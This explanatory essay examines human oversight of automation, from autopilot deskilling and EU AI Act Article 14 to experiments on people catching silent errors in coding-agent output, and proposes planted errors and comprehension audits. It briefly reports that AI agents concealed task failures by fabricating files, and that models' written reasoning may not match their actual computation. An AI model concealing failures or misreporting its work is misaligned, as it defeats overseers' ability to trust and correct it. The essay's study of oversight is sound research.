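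On 16 November 2026 an American safety group, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, gave private pilots similar advice, warning them against relying too heavily on autopilots. Its briefing concerns accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. American general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, has about 40 of these accidents a year, and about half are fatal. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the committee's warning that an autopilot can hide ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor by holding the aircraft steady. The committee advises pilots to fly by hand regularly and to know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

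The figure of 40 includes accidents that had nothing to do with automation. In one set of 41 accidents, for example, 11 pilots flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments, so lack of formal training cannot explain every case.

### Is lost skill a fair price?

The same committee credits better technology with reducing these accidents. Airliners have also become much safer as automation spread. *Pilot Handling Skills*, a review of the subject, attributes part of the benefit to automation reducing pilots' workload and giving them more time to make decisions. On this view, some loss of hand-flying skill is acceptable because automation prevents many more accidents than that loss causes.

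This is a strong argument for keeping the automation, even though better engines, radar and training also helped make flying safer. It is a much weaker argument for letting skills decline, because an airline can use the autopilot on most flights and still make its pilots practise. Airlines have to weigh the benefit of more practice against the risk, time and expense involved. Hand-flying with passengers on board carries a small risk. On arrivals, Casner's pilots missed their assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot and 19% by hand, though that difference could be due to chance. Simulator practice avoids the risk but takes time and money.

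Let *r* be the number of times per million flights that a crew must take over and would crash if they flew badly. Let *q* be the share of crews who would fly that badly. Then

accidents prevented per million flights = *r* · (*q* without extra practice − *q* with it)

If *r* were 1 and practice cut *q* from 0.2 to 0.1, an airline with a million flights a year would prevent one accident every ten years. The experiments don't provide values for *r* or *q*. They show that pilots who have practised recently tend to fly more precisely, but a pilot who strays outside the licence limits in a simulator would usually still land safely.

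To measure the effect of practice on *q*, an airline could randomly assign pilots to different amounts of either hand-flying or working through unfamiliar failures. Examiners who did not know each pilot's assignment would test the pilots at intervals over a year or two, using unexpected failures, some at cruising height. They would record whether each pilot diagnosed the fault and kept the aircraft safe, and how precisely the pilot flew. Pilots would have enough practice when any further improvement from adding more was too small to be worth paying for. Detecting a difference as large as that between Haslbeck's captains and first officers, 26% against 7%, would take roughly 60 pilots in each group.

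Airlines could estimate *r* from the flight data they already record, by counting how often the autopilot disconnects unexpectedly and measuring how close the aircraft then comes to its limits. They cannot rely on pilots' reports alone. After the crash, Air France searched its recorded data and found six more airspeed failures that its pilots had not reported through the safety system.

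## People who approve the work of AI systems

Airline pilots have to show examiners that they can handle a stall. The European Union's AI Act also relies on people to correct machines, but its article on human oversight doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Companies must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

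Making people aware of automation bias probably won't achieve much by itself. When Skitka briefed students on it, they made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. The requirement for a way to stop the system has better support, because a person can sometimes stop a machine safely without knowing what is wrong with it.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must normally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, but each pair shared a screen, and each student could leave the checking to the other. Separate checks should work better, but they will still miss errors if both people start from the same wrong match and find it convincing.

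These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

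Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't provide the oversight that rules of this kind demand. The rule then makes a faulty system look safe, and an agency can adopt the system without fixing it. Something similar happened on the Cambrian line, where the signallers' check was supposed to make up for weaker equipment but could not detect the fault. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

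One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own behaviour (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. The Cambrian signallers could have kept the trains waiting, and nothing suggests that they were tired or careless, but they did not know they needed to intervene because the screen showed old data.

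Another reply to Green's objection is to test the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether people press it at the right time. Green's objection is therefore strong against oversight that exists only on paper, but much weaker against oversight that has passed a realistic test. The phrase "effectively overseen" in Article 14 could cover either kind of oversight.

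### Five conditions and where they fail

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list of what overseers need. To monitor a system, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, which includes having the authority and skill, and an effective action must be available in time. This list is close to detection, diagnosis and intervention, but it distinguishes an overseer who overlooks a clue from one who never had it.

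The right remedy depends on whether operators fail to notice a problem, misinterpret it, or cannot act on it. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not notice the letters "DR" in front of them, so a louder alarm would have helped. The operators at Three Mile Island noticed the rising water level but misinterpreted it. The crew of Ethiopian 302 knew what to do, but by then they could not turn the trim wheel.

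Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct a single AI report, while a colleague looks for trends across thousands of them and a compliance officer can have the system retrained. They turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether overseers then catch more errors.

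### Code that looked fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure this, in people supervising a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each used the agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent error, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

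Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, so *d* in the earlier arithmetic is about 0.39. They usually didn't realize when they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the people who approved the code did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of those cases, the extra checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

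In 35 cases participants produced a result that could have exposed the error. In five of these they did not see what it meant, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in. In another four they recognized the error but failed to fix it.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The table shows how far participants got with silent errors before and after this feedback.

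| Stage reached | Before feedback (36 cases) | After feedback (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced a result that could expose the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the error | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the error after such a check | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed the error by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants checked about as often in both rounds, but after the feedback they fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%. Feedback is a plausible reason, and some participants said it made them more suspicious. But everyone received it, so practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

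A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so a larger experiment is needed to test this difference. Reichenbach's students, however, kept checking carefully long after they had seen their aid fail.

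More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors: advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowledge of the work apparently mattered more than knowledge of the tool.

Successful reviewing was also hard to observe. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent 62% of that time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer who counts keystrokes could therefore mistake a careful reviewer for an idle one, as employers did with the German metalworkers who were listening to their machines.

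The 39% figure from this experiment should not be applied to reviewers in general. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent errors, depending on the task. The researchers had planted the errors, the tasks were short, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the ability to do so. An agent asks its user to approve one action after another, and the user stops reading the requests closely. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's skills fresh, and beginners may never acquire those skills. When a difficult decision comes up, the user knows less about the project than before and finds it easier to approve than to investigate.

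Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them, a mechanism that Bainbridge did not have to consider. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will lead the next version to produce more of them, making it harder to oversee.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. They compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

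Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, but other changes might. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and the patients or the workload may have been different in the second period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have picked up the habit of waiting for the AI to point things out, which would be easier to reverse.

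*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers who were learning to use an unfamiliar programming library. On average, developers who had AI help were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it than those who worked without AI.

These results support the claim that people lose or fail to gain skill when AI does the work. They don't show that overseeing itself harms them, and the training loop is still a hypothesis. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at catching silent errors than people who rarely delegated, though the experiment was small and did not follow anyone over time.

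One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine gives its user a document to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. Dissanayake's second round suggests that people can adapt quickly when someone tells them what they missed, but at work they often find out months later or not at all.

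Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. The three reply that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. Even so, review becomes harder to justify as the error rate falls, whether or not the system is safe enough to run alone. An organization's reviewers could eventually achieve very little and still be too risky to remove.

### How this differs from a cockpit or a plant

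The captain of Qantas 72 could compare his display with instruments that had their own sensors, and refinery operators can send someone to look at a valve. A person who reviews AI output often has only the output and the AI's explanation of it, which is not independent evidence. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, point out that the reasoning an AI model writes down often does not match the computation that produced its answer. The reviewer also has nothing to touch, smell or hear, whereas some pilots detected ice through the control column.

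Reviewing AI work can be easier than flying in one respect, because a reviewer can stop and try again, while a pilot in a dive cannot. A programmer can run the code on a new example, and a lawyer can look up a citation. But these checks take time, and AI can produce work much faster than anyone can check it.

In workshops, Faas and colleagues watched people who knew the subject check an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two sets of 41 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and to concentrate on borderline cases. This is a sensible use of limited time if the AI's errors occur where the reviewer expects them.

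Bodkin and colleagues analysed open-source code changes from 224 organizations, between 54,000 and 162,000 changes a quarter. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers were writing roughly as many comments as before, but spreading them over almost three times as much code. This is only a rough estimate, because the two measures cover different sets of changes.

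Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line because the code is cleaner or because automatic tools deal with some problems before a person looks, so fewer comments do not prove that reviewers miss more errors. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but the share fell below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk.

Errors made by AI systems can also be unusually well hidden. In experiments cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for example by fabricating files. The valve at Milford Haven also misled its operators, but it had not been trained on what operators accept, as AI systems can be.

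### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Bainbridge questioned using human judgement to check a computer that outperforms it. In her day, this concern applied to fairly narrow calculations, but AI systems now also take on broader work, such as diagnosing patients.

Suppose a system diagnoses 83 out of 100 very hard cases correctly, and a physician alone would get 36 right. If the physician reviewed the system's answers by making their own diagnosis and overruling the system whenever the two differed, the final answer would always be the physician's, so there would be 47 fewer correct diagnoses. If their errors were unrelated, the physician would correct about 6 of the system's 17 wrong diagnoses and overturn about 53 of its 83 right ones. A different overlap in their errors would change those two numbers but not the net loss.

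Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm an AI system's diagnosis of it with one test. The physician may also know something about the patient that never reached the system. We therefore cannot judge how well the physician would review the system's diagnoses from how often each is right when working alone. But disagreement alone is a poor reason for the physician to overrule the system.

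*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Several of those answers were at first marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. Anyone who kept trusting those solutions would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

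A manager who disagrees with an AI's choice of job candidate can't settle the disagreement the way physicists can, by going through a calculation line by line. The manager may also never learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

### Remedies

Supervisors can plant known errors in an AI's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This remedy has more experimental support than the others proposed, though most of that evidence comes from older machines. The Berlin experiments showed that people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail, and Dissanayake's participants did better after learning what they had missed. Neither group of researchers tested routine use of planted errors in a real workplace.

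A workplace would need many planted errors to judge one reviewer, because someone who catches 8 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 19% to 64%. The supervisor must also count how often the reviewer overturns correct work, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, which may be much subtler if the AI is better at the work than the people who write the planted errors. Employers could also misuse the results to rate staff, which might make reviewers reject more work to be safe.

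Conklin and colleagues propose an untested system for submarine crews in which AI handles routine computer-security alerts but the operator must regularly review a sample of them. The reviews are meant to keep the operator in practice and to stop the automation from seeming perfectly steady. Participants in the 1993 complacency experiment missed most failures when automation seemed that steady.

Sampling cannot catch many errors directly. A reviewer who sees 5% of the output and catches 39% of the errors in it will catch about 2% of all errors. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, and for that the reviewer needs enough time to examine each sample properly. Simply ordering people to check made little difference in Skitka's experiment.

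Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for AI companies, where AI already writes most of the new code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, call in the people responsible at short notice and ask them to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. Where a share *p* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

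1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 25%, 17 audits would give a 99% chance. With *p* at 5%, it would take 90.

No company has piloted these audits. They would test whether people understand the work, not whether they catch errors in it, though the results for skilled programmers suggest that people who understand the work better also catch more errors. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they might be audited, and cite research by Mosier and colleagues on accountability. That research gives this expectation only limited support, because holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors.

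The last proposal is regular practice without AI, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends but does not test. The idea is reasonable, because pilots who have recently flown by hand fly more precisely. But the Polish study suggests that a little practice may not be enough. Its doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, and those were the ones in which they found fewer adenomas.

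A hospital could find out how much practice doctors need by randomly assigning them to different amounts and comparing their unaided detection rates a year later. If the AI helps doctors find more adenomas, some patients would miss an early diagnosis if doctors practised on them without it. Doctors could instead practise on recorded colonoscopies in which experts have marked the growths, and find out straight away what they missed.
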